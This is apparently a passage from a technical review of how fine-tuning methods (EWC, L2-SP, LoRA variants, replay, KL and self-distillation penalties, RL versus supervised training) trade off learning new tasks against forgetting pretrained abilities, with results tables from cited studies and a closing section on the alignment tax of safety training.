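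Full fine-tuning used a single peak learning rate, so a lower rate might also give some of the benefit of every penalty. The paper otherwise tuned the competing methods fairly, sweeping EWC over seven strengths, L2-SP over five and LoRA over seven combinations of rank and learning rate. But some of its headline comparisons hold equal the number of restricted directions, a number that developers have little reason to care about. Adam-NSCL, an older method that restricts the same directions for every unit in a layer, forgot 0.023 nats and learned 0.635 when it used an existing rule to set the number of restricted directions in each layer. It learned slightly more than per-unit projection with C = 128 and forgot about as much, although it restricted 7.5 times as many directions.

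### Importance-weighted penalties inside LoRA

Sliwa and colleagues tested whether estimates of weight importance also help when LoRA already limits the update. Their method, LaLoRA, puts an EWC-style penalty on LoRA's two factors. They used rank-16 LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They measured retention by the average score on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, the tests Biderman and colleagues used in their earlier LoRA experiments.

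They tried values of λ from 1 to 10⁶ and used validation runs to pick two settings, one that favoured retention and one that favoured the new task. They did the same for a plain L2 penalty on the factors and for MIGU, which updates only the parameters of units with large outputs. MiLoRA has no strength to tune. It starts the adapter in the directions where the pretrained matrix has its smallest singular values, on the assumption that these matter least. The averages over three seeds were:

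| Method | Setting favours | Prior abilities (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA | Retention | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| LaLoRA | New task | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| L2 penalty on the factors | Retention | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| L2 penalty on the factors | New task | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| MIGU | Retention | 63.8 | 25.3 |
| MIGU | New task | 63.8 | 21.3 |
| MiLoRA | | 62.3 | 24.2 |

The results resemble those for OPT-1.3b. With the settings that favour the new task, LaLoRA and the L2 penalty differ by 0.2 points on prior abilities and 0.5 on GSM8K. These differences are too small to show which method is better, since LaLoRA's GSM8K score has a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. With the settings that favour retention, the L2 penalty lowers the GSM8K score by 6.4 points and LaLoRA lowers it by 0.8. Importance estimates therefore help most when the penalty has to be strong.

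MIGU needs no importance estimates or old data, yet its retention setting matched the GSM8K score of LaLoRA's new-task setting and kept 0.3 points more of the prior abilities. But on OPT-1.3b, MIGU did worse than L2-SP. At its default setting it forgot 0.049 nats and learned 0.570, whereas L2-SP at λ = 0.1 forgot about the same amount and learned 0.625.

LaLoRA may also differ from the plain L2 penalty because it penalises only one of LoRA's two factors, B. B starts at zero, and the gradient for the other factor, A, is proportional to B, so the Fisher information for A should be zero if it is computed at the starting point. The L2 penalty also holds A near its random starting values, which restricts learning without protecting any particular ability. Testing an L2 penalty on B alone would separate this effect from that of the importance estimates.

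Sliwa and colleagues estimated importance for LaLoRA from the same three datasets they used to measure retention, so the comparison provides little evidence about abilities outside them. They partly addressed this by estimating importance from one dataset at a time. Using only WinoGrande or only ARC-Challenge still reduced forgetting substantially on all three tests, though using all three datasets worked best. But all three are multiple-choice tests, which can miss damage to written answers.

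The method needs little old data, since one batch from each dataset gave nearly the same result as two or three. Sliwa and colleagues also found that plain LoRA changed different groups of weights fairly uniformly, whereas LaLoRA mainly changed the weights it had marked as unimportant and changed the most important tenth very little. The penalty therefore acted on the intended weights, though this does not show that the estimates of importance were right.

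An estimate that included interactions between weights did not improve on the diagonal Fisher estimate, which ignores them. Sliwa and colleagues suggest that an estimate that is richer for LoRA's small factors may be much cruder for the full matrix, because it treats all of LoRA's low-rank components alike. If so, their result does not show whether interactions matter in full fine-tuning.

### EWC across a sequence of tasks

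Zheng and colleagues' method, EWC-LoRA, trains a model on one task after another and protects what it learned from earlier fine-tuning tasks. It adds up Fisher information from those tasks only, so it does not directly protect what the model learned in pretraining.

They report two scores. Stability measures how much of its best accuracy the model keeps on each earlier task. Plasticity measures how well the model learns each new task, compared with a model trained on that task alone. A method can improve one and worsen the other, as their results for image classification show:

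| Dataset | Stability, plain LoRA | Stability, EWC-LoRA | Plasticity, plain LoRA | Plasticity, EWC-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.6 | 94.5 | 98.9 | 98.0 |
| DomainNet | 81.3 | 91.5 | 97.9 | 93.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 78.6 | 95.6 | 99.6 | 93.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 85.6 | 89.5 | 97.6 | 92.8 |

All four rows use λ = 10⁷, but the amount of plasticity lost for each point of stability gained varies a great deal. On CIFAR-100, EWC-LoRA raised stability by 6.9 points and lowered plasticity by 0.9. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers, it raised stability by 3.9 points and lowered plasticity by 4.8.

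Zheng and colleagues also tried a Fisher estimate computed once, before any fine-tuning, from all the data the model was about to learn. Final accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose only from 83.0 to 83.9 per cent, compared with 87.9 per cent for their usual method, and plasticity fell to 94.7. They attribute this to noise from the sensitivity of the frozen weights. Another possible cause is that an estimate from the upcoming tasks protects the weights those tasks need to change. This is a reason to avoid estimating importance from text that closely resembles the fine-tuning data when using EWC to preserve pretrained abilities.

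The language-model experiments used T5-large and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, each trained on five text-classification datasets in a row, in three different orders. With the Llama model, average accuracy was 63.1 per cent for EWC-LoRA, 60.3 for TreeLoRA and 60.0 for O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for different tasks at right angles. With T5-large, EWC-LoRA reached 76.4 per cent and O-LoRA 75.0. These comparisons do not include plain LoRA, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from the penalty. Average accuracy also combines learning new tasks with retaining earlier ones, and none of the five datasets measures general pretrained ability.

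The hyperparameter tuning may favour EWC-LoRA. Zheng and colleagues tried values of its penalty strength λ from 10 to 10¹⁰, but ran competing methods with their published settings where these existed and with one common set of hyperparameters otherwise.

The best λ also depends on how Fisher information is estimated. The usual shortcut uses the gradient for the label in the data, while the exact definition averages over all possible labels, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. On CIFAR-100, the best λ was 10⁷ with the shortcut and 10⁵ with the exact version, and accuracy was almost the same.

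### LoRA's retention depends on its settings

When Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Python code, LoRA kept more of the pretrained abilities mainly because it had learned less. The results for OPT-1.3b show that the comparison depends heavily on rank and learning rate.

At rank 8 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, LoRA forgot half as much as unpenalised full fine-tuning and learned 0.03 nats less. At rank 32 and the same learning rate, it learned 0.04 nats more than that full fine-tuning run and forgot slightly less. Raising the learning rate to 10⁻³ increased forgetting to 0.360 nats at rank 8 and 0.533 at rank 128, so even the smallest adapter forgot much more than full fine-tuning.

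L2-SP gave a better trade-off than LoRA at moderate levels of learning. Full fine-tuning with L2-SP at λ = 0.01 learned as much as rank-32 LoRA at the lower learning rate and forgot a quarter less. LoRA was better only when learning as much as possible mattered more than forgetting. At rank 128 it learned 0.663 nats, more than any full fine-tuning run with the penalty.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* finds that some LoRA settings create large new singular directions that don't line up with those of the pretrained weights, and that these directions cause the extra forgetting. Sliwa and colleagues cite this as evidence that LoRA's advantage does not always hold. The finding is consistent with the experiment on OLMo 2 1B in which removing the largest direction from each update restored most of the older facts.

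The adapter's initialisation also affects forgetting. LoRA-Null initialises the adapter in directions that inputs from the old text hardly use. In *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting*, this reduced forgetting at rank 128 from 0.284 to 0.122 nats, while learning fell from 0.663 to 0.633. L2-SP at λ = 0.01 learned the same amount but forgot 0.189 nats. Using information about the old data can thus make LoRA competitive with a simple penalty on the full weights, although the rank limit alone did not.

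### Replay compared with penalties

Replay trains on old text directly instead of summarising it in a penalty. In the OPT-1.3b experiments, adding fresh text from the old corpus to a quarter of the small batches that make up each step reduced forgetting from 0.268 to 0.172 nats. Adding it to every small batch reduced forgetting to 0.031 nats.

When the researchers replayed the 2,048 old tokens they had used to set up their method, instead of fresh ones, forgetting rose to 0.725 nats, far more than with no replay. The model probably memorised those few passages and became worse at predicting other old text. With its Fisher information estimated from the same 2,048 tokens, EWC at its best strength reduced forgetting to 0.018 nats. A small sample of old text can therefore be enough to estimate which weights matter, even when it is far too small to train on repeatedly.

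Penalties and replay also need different resources. EWC stores a second copy of the trained weights and an importance value for each weight. Replay needs a steady supply of old text and more computation. If a share ρ of the training steps use old text and the model still trains on all the new data, the number of steps grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). For example, training takes a third longer when a quarter of the steps use old text.

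Replay does not necessarily reduce learning. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) pretrained 150-million-parameter models on web text and fine-tuned them on four million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. They kept the total number of training steps fixed, so more replay during fine-tuning meant less pretraining. For the comparison without replay, they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the new data.

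The right amount of replay lowered the loss on unseen text from the new domain in all three cases. Kotha and Liang measure the gain as data efficiency, which is how many times more new data ordinary fine-tuning would have needed to reach the same loss. The gain ranged from 1.09 times for code to 1.87 times for the domain that benefited most. Replay helped less when the model had seen some of the new domain in pretraining. Once three quarters of the new data had moved into pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm.

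Further experiments tested replay on models with eight billion parameters, using public datasets in place of the private pretraining corpus. Mixing general instruction data into training on web navigation improved accuracy by up to 4.5 per cent. Mixing general web text into 200 million tokens of Basque improved accuracy on Basque reasoning questions by about 2 per cent.

Kotha and Liang measured performance only on the new domain, so their results do not show how much replay improved retention. They do weaken the objection that old text merely takes the place of new text in training. A moderate weight penalty had a similar benefit in OPT-1.3b, where several settings of EWC and L2-SP improved both learning and retention. In both cases, ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset seems to have changed the model more than the new task required.

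We can't yet rank replay against penalties on a full learning–forgetting curve. The curve in *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* includes only methods without replay, and the replay figures above cover only forgetting. By that measure, the strongest replay setting, at 0.031 nats, falls between L2-SP at λ = 0.1 and EWC at 4 × 10⁵.

### The effect of the pretraining optimiser

Pretraining choices can also affect how much of its capability a model loses in later fine-tuning. Some studies of these choices, such as *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, concern plasticity, which is how easily a model learns new tasks. Better plasticity does not guarantee better retention, because a more plastic model might also lose more of what it learned in pretraining.

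*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* compares AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser for pretraining that works on whole weight matrices. Muon splits each update into singular directions and gives them all the same size, so the weights move as far along directions with weak gradients as along those with strong ones.

The researchers pretrained models with between 30 and 600 million parameters on up to 154 billion tokens of web text. They then fine-tuned each on mathematics problems from GSM8K and StackMathQA, on general instructions and on a music dataset. In total, they did nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. After fine-tuning, they measured learning by the loss on unseen text from the fine-tuning dataset and retention by the loss on unseen web text. They then compared the best combinations of learning and retention that each pretrained model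 could reach.

Muon always gave the lower loss at the end of pretraining. When pretraining was short, it also gave the better learning–forgetting curve. With more pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW instead learned more while forgetting less. On StackMathQA, this reversal occurred at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter (about 9.6 billion tokens) for the 30-million-parameter model, but at only 10 per parameter (about 6 billion tokens) for the 600-million-parameter model.

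Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the reversal. The researchers fine-tuned the Muon models with both optimisers over a range of learning rates, but the AdamW models only with AdamW, so the Muon models had more chances to do well. The reversal also remained when they selected pretraining settings for the best results after fine-tuning instead of for the lowest pretraining loss.

They propose that the optimisers leave different safety margins around correct predictions. A language model gives each possible next token a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The margin-to-spread ratio is

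(correct token's logit − average of the other logits) / standard deviation of the other logits

Suppose the correct token's logit leads the average by 8 in two models, and the wrong tokens' logits have a standard deviation of 2 in the first model and 4 in the second. The ratios of lead to standard deviation are then 4 and 2. If we add random noise to every logit, with the same standard deviation as the wrong tokens' logits in that model, a bound in the paper guarantees that, on average, at least 84 per cent of the wrong tokens stay below the correct one in the first model and at least 57 per cent in the second.

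For a simplified memory that stores facts in a single matrix, the researchers proved that ordinary gradient descent gives a larger ratio than Muon after one step, if there are enough facts for the size of the matrix. The advantage grows with the number of facts and approaches a factor of 3π/8, or about 18 per cent larger. Simulations of longer training showed the same trend. In the language models, Muon had the larger ratio after short pretraining and AdamW after long pretraining, which is consistent with the fine-tuning results.

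The ratio may miss something important, because the bound assumes independent random noise on each logit. Fine-tuning can instead shift many answers in the same direction, as it did in the experiments with invented biographies. In language models, the ratio and the forgetting are also only correlated, so another difference between the optimisers could cause both.

The experiments stopped at 600 million parameters, but if the trend with model size continues, it applies to most large models, since a model with seven billion parameters and a trillion pretraining tokens was trained on about 143 tokens per parameter. The experiments also show a limit of penalties that measure only distance from θ0, because two models with the same architecture and pretraining data can forget different amounts while learning the same amount.

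## Experiments on language models: penalties on the outputs

A developer can limit how much the model's predictions change instead of how far its weights move. Kaplan and colleagues tested both on the task of teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B thousands of new facts without making it forget old ones.

### Teaching new facts

Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikipedia, and covered four relations, such as which country a place is in. They asked the model each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model got it right every time and as unknown if it never did. They trained on 8,000 facts of each kind. They measured learning by accuracy on the unknown facts, and retention by accuracy on other known facts about the same four relations, which they kept out of training.

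Under ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at about 93 per cent in the first two epochs, then fell to 78 per cent as the model learned the new facts. A model trained only on known facts ended at 95.8 per cent, so the drop came from learning the new facts rather than the question-and-answer format.

Self-distillation adds a KL penalty toward a copy of the model frozen after one epoch on known facts. At each token position the penalty is

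τ² · KL( softmax(z_teacher/τ) ‖ softmax(z/τ) )

where z stands for the logits and softmax turns them into probabilities. The temperature τ was 0.5, which sharpens both distributions and gives the likeliest tokens more influence. The results below show each method at its best setting, along with one run of much stronger EWC:

| Method | Held-out known facts (%) | New facts learned (%) |
|---|---|---|
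| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay, λ = 50 | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| L2 toward an early snapshot | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| EWC, best balance | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| EWC, λ = 10⁵ | 86.9 | 44.4 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

Self-distillation kept 7.4 points more of the old facts than LoRA and learned 1.4 points less of the new ones. LoRA kept the most among the other methods that learned a similar amount. Strong EWC kept less than self-distillation, even though it limited the model to learning at most half of the new facts.

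The comparison is reasonably fair to the weight penalties. Kaplan and colleagues estimated EWC's Fisher information from known facts similar to the held-out ones, and they anchored the L2 penalty at a snapshot that had already learned the format. They set the L2 penalty's strength so that its gradient matched self-distillation's in size. In a related experiment, a stronger L2 penalty reduced forgetting only by impairing learning.

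With weight decay at λ = 50 and the learning rate used, an unused weight should lose about 92 per cent of its value in one epoch of 1,000 steps, yet the model kept slightly more old facts than without weight decay. Normalisation may have cancelled much of the shrinkage. Half of the training data also consisted of known facts, and training on these would help preserve the weights that the held-out facts needed. Abilities unrelated to these questions may have declined much more.

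The same point limits the result for self-distillation. Half of the contexts Kaplan and colleagues used to compute the KL penalty were known facts about the same four relations as the held-out facts. Every method trained on those known facts, so they can't explain the whole gap between methods. But the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would also protect the model's ability to write code.

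### Why the output penalty worked better

Ordinary training keeps pushing the probability of a new answer toward 1. With a KL penalty at λ = 1 and a temperature of τ = 1, the loss is lowest when the model's prediction is an even mixture of the training answer and the teacher's prediction. The new answer's probability then only has to reach about one half (somewhat more at τ = 0.5), which is enough to make it the model's first choice. The penalty may therefore work partly by keeping training from raising that probability further once the model has learned the fact.

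The remaining half of the probability keeps the teacher's ranking of the alternatives, and this seems to matter too. In an experiment with invented place names, ordinary fine-tuning lowered held-out accuracy by about 10 points. Penalising changes to only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position reduced the drop to about 3 points, matching the full penalty. The drop stayed at about 10 points when the penalty covered 76 random tokens instead, and also with an L2 penalty. The full penalty also reduced the drift in the model's internal representations of old place names from about 11 to 5 per cent, so its effect went beyond the final answers.

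Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of memory, in which learning a fact also shifts the logits for other facts stored in a similar way. A KL penalty limits these shifts directly. A plain weight penalty depends only on the size of the update, not on how many old facts it disturbs.

A teacher frozen after one epoch worked best, and teachers frozen later did steadily worse. With the original pretrained model as the teacher, the student learned new facts much more slowly and ended with lower held-out accuracy than with any other teacher tested. Raising λ to 1.5 reduced forgetting further, but the student needed many more epochs to learn the new facts.

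Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. Held-out accuracy ended at about 85 per cent under ordinary fine-tuning and 95 per cent under self-distillation. Self-distillation helped more with facts that the models had answered correctly only some of the time. Accuracy on these facts fell by 18 to 19 points under ordinary fine-tuning, and self-distillation prevented about nine tenths of that loss.

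Self-distillation did not help with the most weakly held facts, which the model, when given worked examples, sometimes produced but never as its first choice. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on these facts started at about 16 per cent and ended at about 14 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and 13 per cent with self-distillation. Training on known facts alone reduced accuracy to between 4 and 5 per cent, although that run preserved well-known facts best.

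### Instruction data and attention-only training

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, without retuning the penalty. They measured instruction-following with AlpacaEval, in which another model judges answers against reference answers. The figures for facts are from the end of training, and those for AlpacaEval from the fourth of five epochs:

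| Method | Held-out facts (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 82 | about 39 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5 | 50.5 |
| Self-distillation | 85.2 | 52.3 |
| Attention layers only | 86.0 | 47.2 |

Both alternatives ended with better factual accuracy than the original model, probably because they still benefited from learning how to answer. Their factual scores differ by two questions out of 229. Self-distillation's lead over ordinary fine-tuning on AlpacaEval may be due to chance, because the scores come from 200 instructions and the original model's score varied by two points between runs.

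Attention-only training is simpler than self-distillation and needs no teacher, but the model learned almost none of the new facts this way in the earlier experiment. The method may also be less reliable in larger models. Kaplan and colleagues write that training the whole attention block did not prevent forgetting in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, and that they had to train only one of its weight matrices. The smaller model kept its old facts whether they trained the whole block or only one matrix.

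### Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning can keep a model's outputs close to the original model's even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions and tool use, starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward depended only on whether an answer was correct, and they switched off the usual KL penalty.

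Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best combinations of accuracy on the new task and average score on six tests of existing capabilities. Reinforcement learning improved the new task with almost no loss on the existing capabilities. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics. Increasing model size did not remove this trade-off on the science task, where supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed it.

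To find out why, they built a small image experiment that they could run hundreds of times. A network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4 it could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Many different ways of answering could therefore score 100 per cent. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting by its accuracy on that task.

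Write π0 for the original model and π for the fine-tuned one. Forgetting rose along a single curve with KL(π0 ‖ π), measured on the new task's inputs, whichever training method they used. They fitted a quadratic curve to each candidate measure of change and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that it accounts for:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π0 ‖ π) on new-task inputs | 0.96 |
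| KL(π ‖ π0) on new-task inputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in activations (L2) | 0.55 |
| Change in weights (L1) | 0.34 |

The low figure for Fisher-weighted distance is notable because it was calculated from the old task's inputs, as in EWC. In the language models, KL(π0 ‖ π) gave an R² of 0.71, which is still a strong relationship, but other causes could also contribute. The paper does not report the same comparison of measures for language models.

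A further experiment tested whether forgetting depends more on the outputs a network learns to produce than on the training algorithm. Supervised training on the fully correct labels closest to the original network's predictions caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

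### Why reinforcement learning stays close

The digit task shows how much two perfectly accurate solutions can differ in their KL divergence from the original network. Suppose that network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.18 and shares the remaining 0.1 among the odd ones. Discarding the odd answers and rescaling gives each even digit a probability of 0.2, and KL(π ‖ π0) is log(1/0.9), or about 0.11. If the training labels are instead "0" for every even digit, the divergence is log(1/0.18), or about 1.71.

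The rescaled solution is the closest possible one. If a distribution q contains only correct answers, and S is the set of correct answers, then

KL(q ‖ π0) = KL(q ‖ π0(· | S)) − log π0(S)

The last term is fixed, so the divergence is smallest when q equals π0 conditional on a correct answer. Reinforcement learning repeatedly samples from the current model and favours the correct samples, which moves the model toward this kind of solution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this process converges to the closest correct model, but the proof assumes conditions that neural networks do not generally satisfy, so it explains the tendency without guaranteeing it.

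They also tested which feature of reinforcement learning was responsible. An algorithm that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, which also penalises wrong ones. An algorithm that trained on other models' right and wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The important feature was therefore on-policy training, which means training on answers sampled from the current model.

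In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. They ran GRPO with and without a KL penalty of strength 0.05. Learning and forgetting were similar in both cases, with exceptions involving the Llama models and instruction-following.

One of their results complicates the explanation. They sampled answers from the initial model, kept the correct ones and used them for supervised fine-tuning. These answers follow the conditional distribution just described, so training on them should hardly have changed the model. At similar gains on the new task, the model still forgot significantly more than it did with reinforcement learning. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch reduced forgetting substantially. A fixed sample contains only a few of the many answers the model could give, and the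 model may change by memorising them.

### Later tests of the link

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) checked whether KL divergence predicts forgetting in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On one dataset, higher divergence correlated with more forgetting on tests of instruction-following and mathematics. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative. Each combination of model and dataset had only six runs, so these results weaken the claim of a general law without refuting it.

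*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the two kinds of training on science questions, again with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the attention heads' original functions, but the model learned the new task more slowly. The paper also finds that output divergence does not fully predict forgetting.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robotics models, which turn images and instructions into actions, on one task after another. The models forgot little when trained using on-policy reinforcement learning with LoRA. Either replacing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning or removing LoRA brought back catastrophic forgetting, so on-policy training was not enough by itself.

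The strongest disagreement comes from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They suspected that earlier tests were too easy, because many used datasets old enough to have appeared in pretraining. They used reinforcement learning to train models that handle both images and text on a sequence of five tasks released in 2025, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. The models suffered catastrophic forgetting. These experiments measure the loss of skills learned in earlier fine-tuning, which may be easier to lose than skills learned in pretraining.

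### Self-distillation on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which many tasks lack. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses on-policy training with example answers in place of scores. The student model answers without seeing an example, and training moves its token probabilities toward those of a teacher, which is the same model with a worked demonstration in its prompt. The paper reports higher accuracy on new tasks than supervised fine-tuning and substantially less forgetting.

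This method, SDFT, shares its name with an older one. *iSDFT* (2026) explains that the older method generates a set of answers once and then trains on them as fixed data. Kaplan and colleagues' method differs from both because its student trains on the dataset's answers and its teacher sees no demonstration.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a related method, SDPO, whose teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt. In training on programming problems, SDPO gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers led to less learning and more forgetting.

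Longer sequences of tasks gave the opposite result. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained models on mathematics, then science, tool use and programming. With a frozen teacher, SDPO raised accuracy on a competition mathematics test from 32.7 to 56.4 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 44.7. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4 per cent, and its tool-use score was only 9.9 per cent. The model trained with GRPO scored higher than the original in every category at the end.

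The teacher caused much of the problem. SDPO collapsed after the third task when the teacher's weights moved 5 per cent of the way toward the student's at each update. A teacher that follows the student can pick up its errors and then train the student on them. In a shorter experiment on mathematics alone, replacing this teacher with one updated only every ten steps raised average accuracy on five tests from 65.3 to 71.8 per cent.

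Wang and colleagues argue that SDPO is riskier than GRPO because it gives every token its own target, whereas GRPO scores the answer as a whole. Per-token targets speed up learning when the teacher is reliable, but they also reinforce the teacher's formatting habits and errors.

### The inputs on which the penalty applies

A KL penalty computed on the new task's prompts does not directly limit how much the model's answers to other prompts change. In *RL Forgets!*, Luo and colleagues found that GRPO's usual penalty, which covers only the current task's inputs, did not reduce forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the standard penalty had only a modest effect.

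This doesn't contradict the correlation in *RL's Razor*. Divergence on the new task can indicate how much training has changed the whole model, but using a penalty to reduce that divergence may still allow the model's behaviour to change on other tasks.

Luo and colleagues derived a guarantee for the case where the KL is measured on the old task. If rewards span a range B and answers have at most H tokens, then

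change in average reward ≤ B √(H·D/2)

where D is the average KL(π0 ‖ π) per token on the old task's prompts, following answers written by the old model. (Here π0 is the model just before the new task.) The guarantee is loose. For answers of up to 500 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, limiting the loss to 0.05 requires D to be no more than 0.00001. It does identify the relevant inputs, but using it as a penalty requires prompts from the old task. Because these are often unavailable, Luo and colleagues went back to a weight penalty, which holds in place the weights that moved most during earlier tasks.

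OpenAI had a similar problem with InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, when reinforcement learning lowered its scores on some public language tests. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how OpenAI added a term for predicting pretraining text to the usual reward and KL penalty. This repaired the losses better than increasing the KL coefficient did, probably because the KL term covered replies to instruction prompts, whereas the pretraining term covered a much wider range of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) also reports that people rated the replies best when the KL coefficient was about 0.01 or 0.02, and poorly when it was 0 or 2, even with pretraining text in the mix.

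Developers without the original corpus can ask the model to supply the text. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) proposes sampling from the original model with no prompt and mixing the samples into fine-tuning. This approximates a KL penalty, because

KL(π0 ‖ π) = E_{x∼π0}[log π0(x)] − E_{x∼π0}[log π(x)]

and the term with log π0 does not depend on the new weights. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as ordinary next-token training on text from the original model. Such samples reflect what the model tends to write unprompted, so they may rarely include specialised skills. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combines a KL penalty with replay.

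### The direction of the penalty

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the order of the two distributions changes what the penalty discourages. KL(π0 ‖ π) averages over tokens the original model would choose, so it is large when the new model abandons one of them. KL(π ‖ π0) averages over tokens the new model would choose, so it is large when the new model favours something the original found unlikely. Two small cases show the difference:

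| Change in the model's answers | KL(π0 ‖ π) | KL(π ‖ π0) |
|---|---|---|
| Drops an old answer, from 0.5 to 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Adopts a new answer, from 0.001 to 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.76 |

Each case has only two possible answers. KL(π0 ‖ π) looks like the better choice for teaching new facts while keeping old alternatives available. Kaplan and colleagues used this direction, with their early snapshot as π0. Reinforcement learning usually penalises KL(π ‖ π0), which makes sense when the aim is to stop the model from writing strange text that scores well.

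The training objectives also differ in the direction of the KL divergence they minimise. In the standard account given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(target ‖ model) and reinforcement learning minimises KL(model ‖ target). Minimising KL(target ‖ model) spreads the model's probability over everything in the target, so one might expect supervised fine-tuning to forget less.

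Chen and colleagues tested this with bell curves in place of language models. When the model was a single curve, the supervised objective forgot less. To gain 0.9 in overlap with the new task, it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old behaviour, compared with 0.70 for the reinforcement-learning objective. When the model had separate curves for old and new behaviour, the supervised objective forgot more. It lost 0.12 because it moved probability away from the old curve, while the reinforcement-learning objective shifted the new curve and left the old one largely intact.

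The two objectives in this test differed in what they fitted as well as in direction. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the supervised objective fitted only data from the new task, whereas the reinforcement-learning one fitted a mixture that included the old behaviour. Supervised training on the same mixture might have caused much less forgetting.

*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) tested a KL(π ‖ π0) penalty in supervised fine-tuning. It trained Qwen3-8B on financial and science questions, computed the penalty on the answers in the training data, and measured retention on five general tests, including programming and mathematics. With λ between 0.001 and 0.1, weak penalties barely changed forgetting, and stronger ones could reduce learning without restoring the older abilities.

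The penalty's direction may explain part of the contrast with Kaplan and colleagues' success, since this penalty is largest when the fine-tuned model adopts answers to which the original model gave low probability. But the anchor was also the original model, which was the worst teacher in Kaplan and colleagues' tests, and the general tests had much less in common with the training data than Kaplan and colleagues' held-out facts did.

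## Evidence from safety fine-tuning

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests while still helping with ordinary ones. Like other fine-tuning, it can weaken abilities from pretraining. The refusals are also learned, so later fine-tuning can weaken them, even on harmless material such as mathematics problems.

### What safety training costs

Researchers call the loss of other abilities the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured it in OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. They first taught the model to hold conversations, then trained it on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. In the second stage, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and they trained it on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation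 kept getting worse. Commonsense question-answering improved at first and then declined.

"Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF" compared early stopping, L1 and L2 penalties toward the weights from before preference training, LoRA, and a distillation penalty on the squared change in the outputs. All of these reduced the alignment tax but also the reward. Averaging the weights from before and after preference training gave the best trade-off almost everywhere. This is the same WiSE-FT formula that removed forgetting in OPT-1.3b.

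The success of averaging is hard to reconcile with the view that distance from θ0 measures forgetting. If training with an L2-SP penalty reaches the minimum of the penalised loss, no other weights at the same distance from θ0 do better on the new objective, so averaging could at best match that result. Either distance is a poor measure of what the model forgets, or training did not get close to the minimum.

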